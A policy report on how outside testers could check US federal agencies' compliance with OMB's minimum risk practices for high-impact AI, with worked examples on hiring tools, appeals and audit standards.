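# Third-party testing of AI products for government agencies: what it can verify

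## What US agencies must do before using high-impact AI

Third-party testing of an AI product is testing by an organisation that neither built nor uses it. Some US federal agencies are considering it because they use AI in decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or a benefit, and because much of the evidence that these products work comes from the officials and vendors who run them. What an outside tester could usefully check depends on what the government already requires of agencies.

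Most of those requirements are in a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for the rest of the executive branch. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is dated 3 April 2025, and officials usually call it M-25-21. It replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Biden administration document that had separate labels for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. M-25-21 has a single label, high-impact AI, and sets minimum risk management practices for it (the "minimum practices" from here on). These bind nearly every executive agency, but not the intelligence community, and they do not cover AI in national security systems.

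Each agency must also have a chief AI officer. This official maintains the agency's use case inventory (the list of AI uses that most agencies send to OMB and publish every year), sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, and oversees compliance with the minimum practices. OMB also makes the officer responsible for promoting AI adoption across the agency, which can conflict with overseeing compliance.

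### Which uses count as high-impact

In OMB's definition, a use of AI is high-impact if it passes two tests. The agency must rely on the output as "a principal basis" for what it decides or does, and the result must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of these interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
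- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition of high-impact must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the determination and its reasons.

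The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, has worked through examples of hiring uses that are high-impact and ones that are not. Suppose an agency buys a screening tool that reads job applications and sets it to score applicants against a crediting plan, the agency's scheme for awarding points for experience and skills. A human official certifies the resulting ranking but cannot see how the tool produced any score. Under OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), this use should count as high-impact even though an official signs off on the ranking.

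An agency might use the same tool only to find and summarise the passages of an application that bear on the minimum qualifications, with references to the source. An official reads the application itself and decides from that. OPM considers this use generally outside the definition of high-impact AI because the official's own review of the record justifies the decision.

The software is identical in both cases, and the classification turns on what the official does with its output. OPM accepts the consequence: where officials in practice ratify the output without looking at the underlying record, the use is high-impact whatever the workflow chart shows. (These are OPM's views, formed in consultation with OMB. Each agency still makes its own determination.)

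Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still not be classified as high-impact. Anex-Ries told Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, that AI support for evaluating individual applicants was the "most striking example". The objection seems right, at least about the practical risk, because an official who reads the AI's summary first may well let it shape how they read the application, and the main proof that the review was independent is a file that the agency itself keeps. Agencies do not have to apply any of the minimum practices to a use that falls outside the definition. They do not always classify uses correctly. In September 2026, an inspector general told the Small Business Administration that it needed better classifications of its high-impact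 uses, according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

### The seven minimum practices

For every high-impact use, OMB requires the following.

1. Pre-deployment testing. The agency tests the AI before using it and prepares plans to mitigate its risks, with an eye to the results it expects in the real world. If it cannot get at the source code, model or data, it must test some other way, for instance by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by handing evaluation data to the vendor and getting results back.
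2. An AI impact assessment. The agency completes this document before deployment and updates it periodically for as long as it uses the AI.
3. Ongoing monitoring. The agency runs tests and periodic human reviews, where feasible, to find harm to performance or security and possible breaches of privacy or civil rights law. The monitoring has to be able to detect changes in the system, in its data and in the setting where people use it.
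4. Human training and assessment. The people who operate the AI need enough periodic training to interpret its output, act on it and manage its risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it.
5. Human oversight, intervention and accountability. These must suit the use in question, and where practicable the AI must have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
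6. Remedies or appeals. People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. The agency may adapt an appeals process that it already has.
7. Feedback from end users and the public. The agency gives both groups a way to comment on the use, where appropriate, and takes the comments into account in its decisions about the AI. OMB's suggested methods range from watching people use the system to public hearings.

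OMB sets no numerical requirements for these practices, such as a minimum accuracy, a sample size for tests or an interval for training, and several of them apply only "where feasible" or "when appropriate". Two agencies could run very different tests on the same screening tool and both report that they had done pre-deployment testing.

### The impact assessment and its independent reviewer

The impact assessment holds much of the evidence about the other practices. OMB requires it to have seven parts. The agency first states the AI's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the existing process, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. It then describes the data behind the AI, how the developers collected and prepared it, and whether the data and the model are fit for the purpose. The third part covers potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and any planned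 mitigations. The fourth is a schedule for reassessment, including what happens after a significant modification, and the fifth summarises costs and expected savings. The last two are the results of an independent review and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

OMB requires the "independent" reviewer to be someone "within the agency who has not been involved in the development". An employee of another office in the agency can therefore do the review. On the plain wording, an outside firm cannot, although it could supply evidence for the reviewer to read. Involvement in development is the only disqualification, so OMB does not exclude a colleague who will use the product, or one who answers to the same manager as the product lead (the official or vendor employee responsible for the product).

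The reviewer only has to examine the written impact assessment for concerns or gaps, and need not run the product. The agency must put any comments from the reviewer in the file and show them to the person who accepts the risk, but that person can still sign.

M-25-21 does not require third-party testing, though it lets agency AI governance boards consult external experts as needed and encourages agencies to keep testing the AI they buy. A vendor may run the pre-deployment test on data the agency supplies, so an agency can comply fully without any other organisation testing the product.

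### The deadline, the exceptions and later changes

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the minimum practices for their high-impact uses and to be ready to report this to OMB. The evidence of how many did so comes mostly from their own records. When a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI functionality. This can mean switching off the screening tool's scoring feature while keeping the database behind it.

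An agency can go ahead without meeting every practice in two ways. First, its chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a specific application. OMB allows this only after a written finding, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Second, the agency can run a pilot of limited scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must let people who interact with the AI opt in or out when possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable.

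OMB does not appear to have amended M-25-21 as of early December 2026. The memorandum was in force on 27 August, when OPM told agencies to follow it wherever OPM's own guidance is inconsistent with it. A later OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), separately required agencies to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026 so that contracts for large language models include terms on those principles. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "AI", but the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name*.

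### Model, product and use case

A claim that someone "tested the AI" can refer to at least three things. The model is the component that turns inputs into outputs by computational or statistical methods. In the screening tool, it might be a large language model that the vendor licenses from another company. The product is everything the agency buys: the model, the vendor's instructions to it, its settings, its connection to the applications database and the screen on which officials read the results. The use case is the use of the product for one agency task, such as ranking applicants for the agency's accounting jobs.

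The minimum practices apply to each use case. A model's high score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it will rank accountants, because the benchmark did not include the agency's crediting plan, applicants or officials. Even a thorough test of the whole product in one agency may not apply to another that uses it differently. OMB allows some reuse by telling agencies to streamline approvals, where possible, for closely related uses with substantially similar risks.

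A test result can become unreliable when either the product or its use changes. The vendor might replace the underlying model but keep the product's name. Or the agency might test a tool on accountants, then use it to rank air traffic controllers without changing the code. Either could be what OMB calls a significant modification, a change to the AI or its context of use that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. The impact assessment must set out in advance how the agency will reassess the AI after such a modification.

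### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a product or process meets a stated requirement. Validation means checking that a product does its intended job in the setting where people use it.

The screening tool's requirements include correctly applying veterans' preference, the legal advantage that many former service members have in federal hiring. OPM tells agencies to verify that AI-assisted rating and ranking do this, both before deployment and periodically afterwards. A tester could write several hundred fictional applications, work out how the law requires each one to be treated, run them through the tool and count the errors. This verification gives a fairly clear-cut result because the tester knows the right answers beforehand.

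Validation is harder, because it means checking whether the tool's high scorers would make good accountants. The tester might ask experienced accountants to rate a sample of past applications without seeing the tool's scores, then compare their ratings with those scores. The tester might also follow up on the people the agency hired. A tool that applies the crediting plan flawlessly could still fail validation if the plan awards points for the wrong experience.

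OMB's advice on buying AI encourages both kinds of check "where practicable" but does not require them. It says agencies should document what the AI can and cannot do, test it in real-world conditions, and make sure that the vendor has not trained the system on the test data. If the screening tool's vendor has already trained it on the sample applications and the experts' ratings, its agreement with the experts may reflect memorised ratings more than an ability to assess applications, and it could perform much worse on new applicants.

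### A testing contract in outline

The minimum practices in M-25-21 suggest what an outside testing contract would contain, though the memo has no template for one. The agency and the tester are the parties. A contracting officer signs for the agency, and the office that will use the product explains its purpose. The tester needs the vendor's cooperation, but the vendor is usually not a party. The agency's separate contract with the vendor therefore has to provide for the tester's access.

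The statement of work is the part of the contract that defines the job. For the screening tool, it would name the product version, the use case, the requirements to verify, the question to validate, the deliverables and the dates. The tests might be the veterans' preference check, the comparison with expert ratings, and repeat runs to see whether an application gets the same score each time. The report would give the methods, results and examples of failures, and list whatever the tester could not examine.

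The timing of testing is less settled. Under M-25-22, a companion memorandum on procurement, agencies are expected to determine at the outset whether a purchase involves high-impact AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. But the Federation of American Scientists, in *Emerging Technology*, described earlier federal guidance as hard to navigate on when in a purchase to conduct the risk and impact assessments. Testing before choosing a vendor lets an agency reject a product at little cost, while testing after the purchase gives better validation because it can use the product as the agency has configured it.

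The finished report becomes evidence for the impact assessment. The internal reviewer can comment on it, and the official who accepts the risk decides whether to sign. OMB encourages agencies to have someone accountable for the outcome of the program using the AI accept the risk. That person may be under pressure to get the product running.

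## Why agencies look for outside testers

M-25-21 lets each agency decide whether to hire an outside tester. The clearest public requests for outside testing come from defense and intelligence agencies, but much of their AI is outside the memorandum's scope. The evidence that civilian agencies want it is less direct. Their officials have described problems that outside testing might ease, but mostly as general problems with buying or running AI.

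Many of those accounts come from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO interviewed officials at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs (VA) and Commerce, and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying. It also looked closely at 13 AI acquisitions, from all of these agencies except Commerce, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements. The acquisitions ranged from facial comparison at airports to a system for assessing veterans' benefit claims.

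GAO chose the 13 for variety, so they do not represent federal AI purchases as a whole. It drew its list of difficulties from the interviews, keeping those that most of the five agencies raised and then confirming them with all five. The review is therefore good evidence of what officials find hard, but weaker evidence of how often AI products fail.

Testing was one of the six difficulties on the list, and officials at all five agencies had trouble working out how to test AI before and after signing a contract. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that develops measurement standards, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. An outside tester would face the same problem. GAO's four recommendations, which the agencies accepted, were about recording lessons from AI purchases,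 including contract terms on testing, so that other agencies can reuse them. GAO did not recommend hiring an outside tester.

### Too few experts

Officials at every agency in the review said they had limited access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. At VA, the team buying the benefit claims system struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because it lacked technical expertise. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who were buying a tool to detect unusual network activity, reported delays because they had trouble getting data scientists.

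Staff cuts have made this worse in at least some places. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas said the department was short of contract support as well as staff, so cuts can make outside help attractive but also leave an agency unable to pay for it. He proposed more automation, using AI agents with minimal privileges and tools that monitor them continuously.

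### Products that vendors control

Most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for services. When an agency buys AI as a service, the vendor typically runs the software and can change it after the agency has tested it. An agency may also receive AI it didn't ask for. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that met no requirement GSA had set.

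The contract can also stop an agency from getting the tests it wants. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool to help communities write plans for reducing disaster risks. FEMA placed the order under an existing contract to meet its deadlines, and officials then found they could not require the vendor to do more testing after the purchase. FEMA has since retired the tool.

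Some developers also don't share their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the government could do far more with the weights than with ordinary access to a model. Anthropic, one of four companies that had just won Pentagon contracts, told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. Hiring an outside tester would not change this, because the tester can examine only what the vendor agrees to share.

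GSA has tried to address part of the problem through contract terms. Its new clause for AI purchases took effect on 19 October 2026, although contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts. The clause allows the government to run automated assessments of a large language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must also notify the government within seven calendar days of any material change that makes outputs materially more biased, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance.

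This helps agencies whose contracts include the clause. But the vendor is still the first to judge whether a change is material, and the agency needs someone who can run and interpret the assessments.

### The product lead's interest in a good result

A product lead usually knows the product better than anyone else in the agency, and often has a stake in its success. There is little direct public evidence that product leads overstate how well their products work, but there is better evidence that an agency's assurances can differ from its own records. After the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices, a NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails. NASA's inventory showed that the agency was still developing monitoring protocols and had not completed the independent review, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies.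 Not all were ready*.

Important knowledge can also go unrecorded without anyone acting in bad faith. FEMA had another tool, since retired, that assessed disaster damage from aerial images. Officials noticed that the model struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. GAO found that they told the vendor about these problems but did not document them. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months. GAO pointed out that staff elsewhere in FEMA who used the same contract might not benefit from what their colleagues had learned. A written report from an outside tester could have warned them of the same problems.

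Insiders do sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions. One VA tool searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. VA officials retired it before it went into production because they decided it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. This suggests that product teams can judge their own products honestly, at least when a cheaper alternative exists. However, these officials left no record of the lessons.

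Agencies also have an interest in how they classify their uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's compliance plan (EPA, 2025) described setting up structures and methods to evaluate AI projects. By April 2026 the agency had reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, and its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, which exempted them from the minimum practices.

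The Energy Department may well have been right, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the agency that makes the classification also avoids the work. A tester hired only to test the product's performance would not check the classification.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that independent assessment of companies' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. That means the buyer of such a system does not normally have to show that a supplier is untrustworthy before asking for an independent check. The same reasoning seems to apply to a product lead inside an agency.

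### Many use cases to check at once

Federal agencies more than doubled their reported use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and each high-impact use needs its own evidence. VA has the largest known backlog of evidence to check. In April 2026 its inventory had 90 deployed high-impact uses with nine compliance fields each, or 810 entries. VA had filled them in, but a completed field does not show how good the evidence is. Checking it would take several kinds of expertise, because the uses include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams.

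Most of the other agencies that FedScoop described had far fewer high-impact uses. The Labor Department and NASA each listed one, and the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified none. An agency with a single high-impact use has no backlog, but it may still hire an outside tester because one product cannot keep a permanent test team busy.

### What agencies have sought and bought

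The Pentagon was looking for outside AI testers well before M-25-21. In February 2021 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked companies to bid for testing and evaluation work that would support the Defense Department and "the entire U.S. government", according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence*. The center planned several blanket purchase agreements, which set terms and prices in advance so that offices can order work when they need it. The ceiling on orders was more than $249 million, but this does not show how much testing took place.

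The Army's program for shared AI infrastructure, Project Linchpin, includes a contract for test and evaluation services. It was one of the 13 acquisitions in GAO's review.

More recently, the Defense Intelligence Agency sent industry its *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) on 12 January, with responses due by 6 February. Agencies use such requests to collect ideas, without committing to buy anything. The agency wanted methods that would work across the whole organisation and on networks with different levels of classification, but could be adapted to particular missions. It was especially interested in automation that would allow continuous testing from development through to daily use.

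The agency said its main reasons were to speed up the adoption of AI and to get evidence that would build confidence among users, senior leaders and the people who authorise deployment. Those goals are compatible when a product works well, but if it does badly, a tester whose client wants faster adoption could come under pressure to soften the result.

The Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have sought an evaluation harness and methods for creating benchmarks through a project called Mystic Depot. An evaluation harness is software that connects to AI models, runs tests on them and reports the scores. The benchmarks should be hard to game and reflect real missions, according to *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (Jamison, 2026). The system should also be able to check whether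 people working with AI do better than either alone. Responses were due by 24 March 2026.

With a harness, the government would buy testing equipment that it could use to run the tests itself. Under a contract like the Army's, it pays another organisation for testing services. A civilian agency with one hiring tool to check and nobody who knows how to check it would need something closer to the Army's arrangement.

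These projects cover the performance and security of AI systems, but several of the seven minimum practices concern people and procedures, such as staff training and appeals. So none of the projects is a model for checking all seven.

### Testing by other parts of government

An agency can also get some outside testing from another part of government. In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI models before buying them. Before a model is added, it goes through three evaluations: one for safety problems such as hate speech, one for how well it answers questions, and a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make it fail. Agencies can then compare models side by side and see scores for bias, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025).

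USAi saves agencies from each running the same basic tests. It also lets staff try a model on their everyday work, and GSA cannot see the usage data their agency collects. But GSA's evaluations cover only the model, so a good score on USAi would be little evidence that a hiring tool built on that model applies veterans' preference correctly. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, described the scores as a "foundation or baseline" and said agencies are still obliged to vet what they buy.

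GSA is independent of the vendors and of the office that will use the product, but it has some stake in the results. It negotiates government-wide deals with some of the companies whose models it evaluates, and it promotes the adoption of AI.

In 2026 GSA brought in NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to strengthen its AI evaluations. The center will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows, and the two plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The workflow tests could be the most useful part for high-impact uses, because they would include the agency's own tasks. But GSA did not answer questions about its current evaluation methods, its scoring or whether it would publish the results, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

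In July 2026, NIST unveiled a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If NIST keeps the data from developers, a model cannot score well by memorising the answers. An agency with limited expertise could use the grades to rule out weak models, then focus its own effort on the rest of the product.

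VA is moving towards hands-on technology challenges to learn more from vendors before it buys, according to Federal News Network's *VA wants industry to ‘show, not tell’ in technology buying* (2026). Similarly, the Pentagon's Maven program, which uses AI to find potential targets in images, gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. This kind of trial is harder to fake than a written proposal. But it happens before the agency has fully configured the product and trained its staff, so the agency would still have to test the version it ends up using.

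### The case against contracting out

One objection to outside testing is its cost. VA would need 90 tests to cover every high-impact use thoroughly, and more whenever the agency or a vendor made a significant change. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review already found AI prices hard to understand, and Army officials said government buyers often underestimate the total cost. Their comments were about AI systems and do not show what a test would cost, but a testing contract would come out of the same budgets.

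The main argument for paying for tests is that they can prevent larger losses. GSA officials told GAO that they need repeated tests to judge whether a new version of a model is worth its often much higher price. Agencies could also share results for similar uses of the same product, but this is hard at present because none of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined was systematically recording what it had learned. Without such records, several agencies could end up paying for much the same test.

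Delay is probably the more serious problem. Senior VA leaders told GAO that contracts under the standard federal purchasing rules can take two years to award. That figure is for contracts in general, but even if a testing contract took only half as long, the vendor could easily replace the model in the meantime. The tester's report might then describe a product the agency no longer uses.

Agreements like the ones the Pentagon planned in 2021 would avoid much of this, since an agency could approve several testers in advance and order a test under an existing contract. Agencies would need to be careful with the terms, though. FEMA also used an existing contract to save time, and as a result it could not require the tests it wanted. Automated tests would also save time, because a tester could write them once and the agency could rerun them after each update.

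The third objection is that an agency that contracts out its testing may lose the ability to test, or never develop it. Officials who could not set criteria for choosing an AI vendor may find it just as hard to choose a tester, or to notice when a report misses something important or a tester is too close to the vendor. Such closeness is a known risk in cloud security, where companies pay the "independent" assessors who assess them, according to *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026).

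Shanahan told DefenseScoop that confidence in a model comes from both the company sharing its test results and "the government's ability to do this themselves". Khlaaf said in the same article that the Pentagon had recently cut its operational test office in half. Contractors could do some of that office's work, but they cannot decide for the government how much risk to accept.

An agency can use a testing contract to build its staff's skills as well as to get a report. The Mystic Depot notice, for example, requires vendors to supply training materials with their benchmark methods. An agency could also ask the tester to work alongside a few agency staff and hand over the test cases at the end.

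The agency should still do some of the work itself. Under M-25-22, OMB's memorandum on buying AI, agencies should define their own test data, keep it out of the vendor's reach, and make it as close as possible to what the product will handle in use. For the hiring tool, this means the agency's personnel specialists would choose the sample applications, including difficult ones, such as an application from a veteran whose military job title does not match any civilian occupation. A contractor can run those applications through the tool and count the errors, but it would probably not know which ones to include.

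## Turning a required practice into something a tester can check

A tester who counts the hiring tool's errors has to know what an error is. The law defines this for veterans' preference, but most of the minimum practices have no such definition. OMB requires agencies to provide "sufficient" training, cover the "appropriateness" of the data in the impact assessment, and offer "timely" human review, but it defines none of these words.

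Suppose an agency asks a tester whether the officials who use the hiring tool have had enough training. The tester can find out how many took the course and how long it lasted, but can't judge whether that was enough until someone says what the training should achieve. The agency might require every official to have taken the course in the past year and to spot at least eight of ten errors planted in sample rankings. The tester can check both requirements, and a second tester should get roughly the same answer.

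Auditors call this kind of statement a criterion. GAO describes criteria, in its standards for government audits, as the required or desired state of whatever the auditor is examining. Good criteria are relevant, reliable, objective and understandable, and do not cause the auditor to leave out anything significant. "Every official took the course" is objective and easy to understand, but an official who took the course and learned nothing would still meet it.

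GAO presumes that criteria prescribed by law or policy are suitable unless there are signs that they are not. This presumption is not much help with M-25-21, which sets no numerical requirements.

### Who should set the criteria

OMB could set the criteria itself, which would make results comparable across agencies. But high-impact uses range from hiring to reading medical scans, and training that suits a personnel official would not suit a doctor. OMB also wants risk management to be proportionate to the expected risk. It could still standardise what does not depend on the use, such as by requiring agencies to write down their criteria before a test and publish them.

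The vendor usually knows best what its product can do, but it benefits from a criterion that is easy to meet. Its performance figures are therefore a reasonable starting point for setting one, but they aren't enough on their own.

The case for letting the tester set the criteria is better, since under GAO's standards auditors identify suitable criteria themselves. But deciding how many qualified applicants the tool may wrongly reject means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and under M-25-21 an agency official has to accept that risk. The agency therefore seems the right body to set the criteria, with the tester advising on what it can measure.

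The agency might choose criteria it already knows the product meets. It would help to set the criteria before anyone sees results and to have someone other than the product lead approve them. The tester should also be free to report that a criterion the product met was too weak.

### Four questions to ask of any practice

A tester can ask the same four questions about each of the minimum practices:

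1. Does it exist?
2. Is it suitable, meaning that it would do its job if people followed it?
3. Is it carried out?
4. Does it have the intended effect?

Federal managers already ask something similar about internal controls, the procedures that keep an agency's work lawful and accurate. Under GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, they assess whether a control is well designed, whether it is in place, whether staff applied it consistently over the period in question, and whether the person applying it had the authority and competence to do so. A badly designed control cannot be effective even if staff follow it faithfully.

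The question about effects has a precedent in information security. In the assessment step of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), assessors determine whether security and privacy controls are working as intended and whether they are "producing the desired outcome".

Later questions on the list generally take more work to answer. A single document can show that a practice exists, but to measure its effect, the tester needs an independent way to know what the right result would have been. A testing contract should therefore state which questions it covers for each practice. Otherwise, a finding that "the agency has an appeals process" could mean only that a web page describes one.

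### Appeals, worked through

Take an applicant whom the hiring tool has ranked too low and who wants a human to look again.

To show that an appeals process exists, the tester looks for a published way to appeal this type of decision. A process the agency already had, such as one for dismissed employees, may not be open to a rejected applicant. A simple criterion is that every rejection notice explains how to ask for a human review, which the tester can check in an afternoon by reading the notices.

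The process is suitable only if the people affected can use it. An applicant who learns only that they were "not among the best qualified" may not know that AI scored the application, let alone which part it misread. The agency's criteria might be that the notice gives the main reason for the score, applicants can file a request without a lawyer, and the reviewer sees the original application and can change the result.

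Timing is part of the design too. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, put the average time to hire at 87 days. If an agency allows itself 90 days to review a rejection, the job will probably have gone to someone else by the time an applicant wins, even if the reviewers meet their deadline.

Staff carry out the process mainly by answering cases on time. The criterion might be that a human reviewer answers nine in ten requests within 15 working days and all of them within 30. The tester takes the requests from the past six months and compares the dates of receipt and reply. Incoming messages are a better starting point than the agency's case log, because the log leaves out any request that nobody entered. If there were no requests, the records can't show whether staff carry out the process. The tool may make few mistakes, or applicants may not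 be able to find the channel, and the tester might have to send test appeals to learn which.

The intended effect is that wrong decisions get reversed. Suppose the agency rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Twenty people ask for a review, including five of those 50, and the reviewers reverse the decision for four of the five. The agency can truthfully report that its reviewers corrected 80% of the wrong decisions they reviewed, but the process corrected only 8% of all the wrong decisions. The agency has to decide beforehand which figure its criterion refers to.

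The tester could not learn from the appeals files that 50 rejections were wrong. To estimate that number, the tester would need experts who don't know the original results to assess a random sample of all rejected applications, including those of people who never appealed. Agencies can much more easily calculate the share of appeals that succeed, but this figure is hard to interpret. A low success rate could mean that the tool is accurate or that reviewers defer to it.

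### Pre-deployment testing

A pre-deployment testing practice exists if the agency has a test plan and a report that both predate deployment. It is suitable if the test could have exposed the failures that matter, which means running the version the agency will use on applications like the ones it receives. The agency has carried out the testing if it ran every planned case and reported all the results, including any failures it later explained away.

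Testing a product before use is meant to keep it out if it isn't good enough, or to show what needs fixing first. A tester can check whether the agency acted on the failures it found, then compare the error rate in the test with the error rate in the first few months of use. If the error rate in use is much higher, the test was probably too easy.

An agency can complete pre-deployment testing even if the product performs poorly. OMB requires agencies to have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but it does not define that level. The agency therefore has to set a pass mark, which is partly a statistical question because a product can do well on a small sample by luck.

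### What a SOC 2 report covers

Vendors can sometimes offer an audit report as evidence. A common one is the SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines the controls at a service provider, such as a cloud company. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

A Type 1 SOC 2 report describes the controls as of a single date, and a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to 12 months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). In a Type 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and whether they operated effectively throughout the period. The auditor also describes the tests and their results (*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022). In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, the auditor samples former employees and confirms that the company properly revoked their access.

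Of the four questions, a Type 1 report covers whether controls exist and are suitable, and a Type 2 report also covers whether staff carried them out. For appeals, a tester can do only something like a Type 1 review before deployment, because nobody has appealed yet. An agency that wants to know whether reviewers answer on time has to commission a second review some months later. If the agency has substantially changed the procedure in between, GAO's approach to internal controls would be to evaluate each version separately.

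Neither type would normally show that the hiring tool ranks people correctly. The Type 2 opinion addresses whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the vendor met its own service commitments and system requirements, which may not include veterans' preference.

### Criteria from AI standards

NIST also published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, which is separate from its security framework of almost the same name. The AI framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is mainly useful to a tester as a list of things that need criteria. For example, it recommends that organisations give affected people a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and that they use that feedback when evaluating the system. It doesn't specify how quickly an agency should answer an appeal or how many wrong decisions it should catch.

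ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which it runs its AI work. An outside body can therefore certify that an organisation meets these requirements. For example, the organisation must define and document its requirements for data quality and make sure its data meets them. A tester can ask for this document, but the organisation decides what goes in it.

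A vendor could hold a valid certificate and still sell a tool that misapplies veterans' preference. The certification auditor checks that the vendor has a process for setting requirements, testing against them and dealing with failures. The auditor would not normally rerun the tests, and would have no reason to look at how a particular agency has set up the tool. The certificate still has some value, because a certified vendor is more likely to have the test reports and version records that a tester needs.

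GAO's 2021 AI accountability framework is closer to a working checklist. Its four principles cover governance, data, performance and monitoring, and it lists questions for auditors and third-party assessors to ask about each practice. M-25-21 does not require agencies to use any of these documents, so a testing contract should name the parts it relies on and add the numbers they leave out.

### Whether the use is high-impact at all

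The minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses, and agencies differ in how they decide which uses qualify. The Energy Department's working group wrote a checklist, while the Transportation Department has a committee that advises its chief AI officer, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. As Anex-Ries pointed out to FedScoop, agencies have often concluded that a tool is not high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly.

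OPM's August 2026 memo on hiring will probably lead agencies to classify fewer AI uses as high-impact. Starr wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious", partly because a personnel official who tries AI risks being accused of misuse while others get the benefits. In OPM's view, even a tool that scores applicants can fall outside the high-impact definition, but only if the official can trace each score to the crediting plan and the applicant's own answers, confirm that it is correct, and justify the decision from the underlying record. OPM does not consider it enough for the official to restate the AI's reasons in writing without checking them against the application.

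The exemption thus depends on the official's independent review, and a tester can ask the four questions about that practice. The agency's workflow document may show that the review exists and is well designed. It is harder to establish whether officials carry it out. Ongoing monitoring might reveal rubber-stamping, but it is one of the minimum practices, which exempt uses do not have to follow.

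OPM has partly dealt with this. Its model wording for a classification decision commits the agency to revisiting the decision if tests or audits show that the review is not working as documented, but the wording is optional. None of OPM's five periodic checks for exempt hiring uses, such as the one on veterans' preference, covers whether officials review the record themselves. An agency could easily go years without a test result that would make it reconsider.

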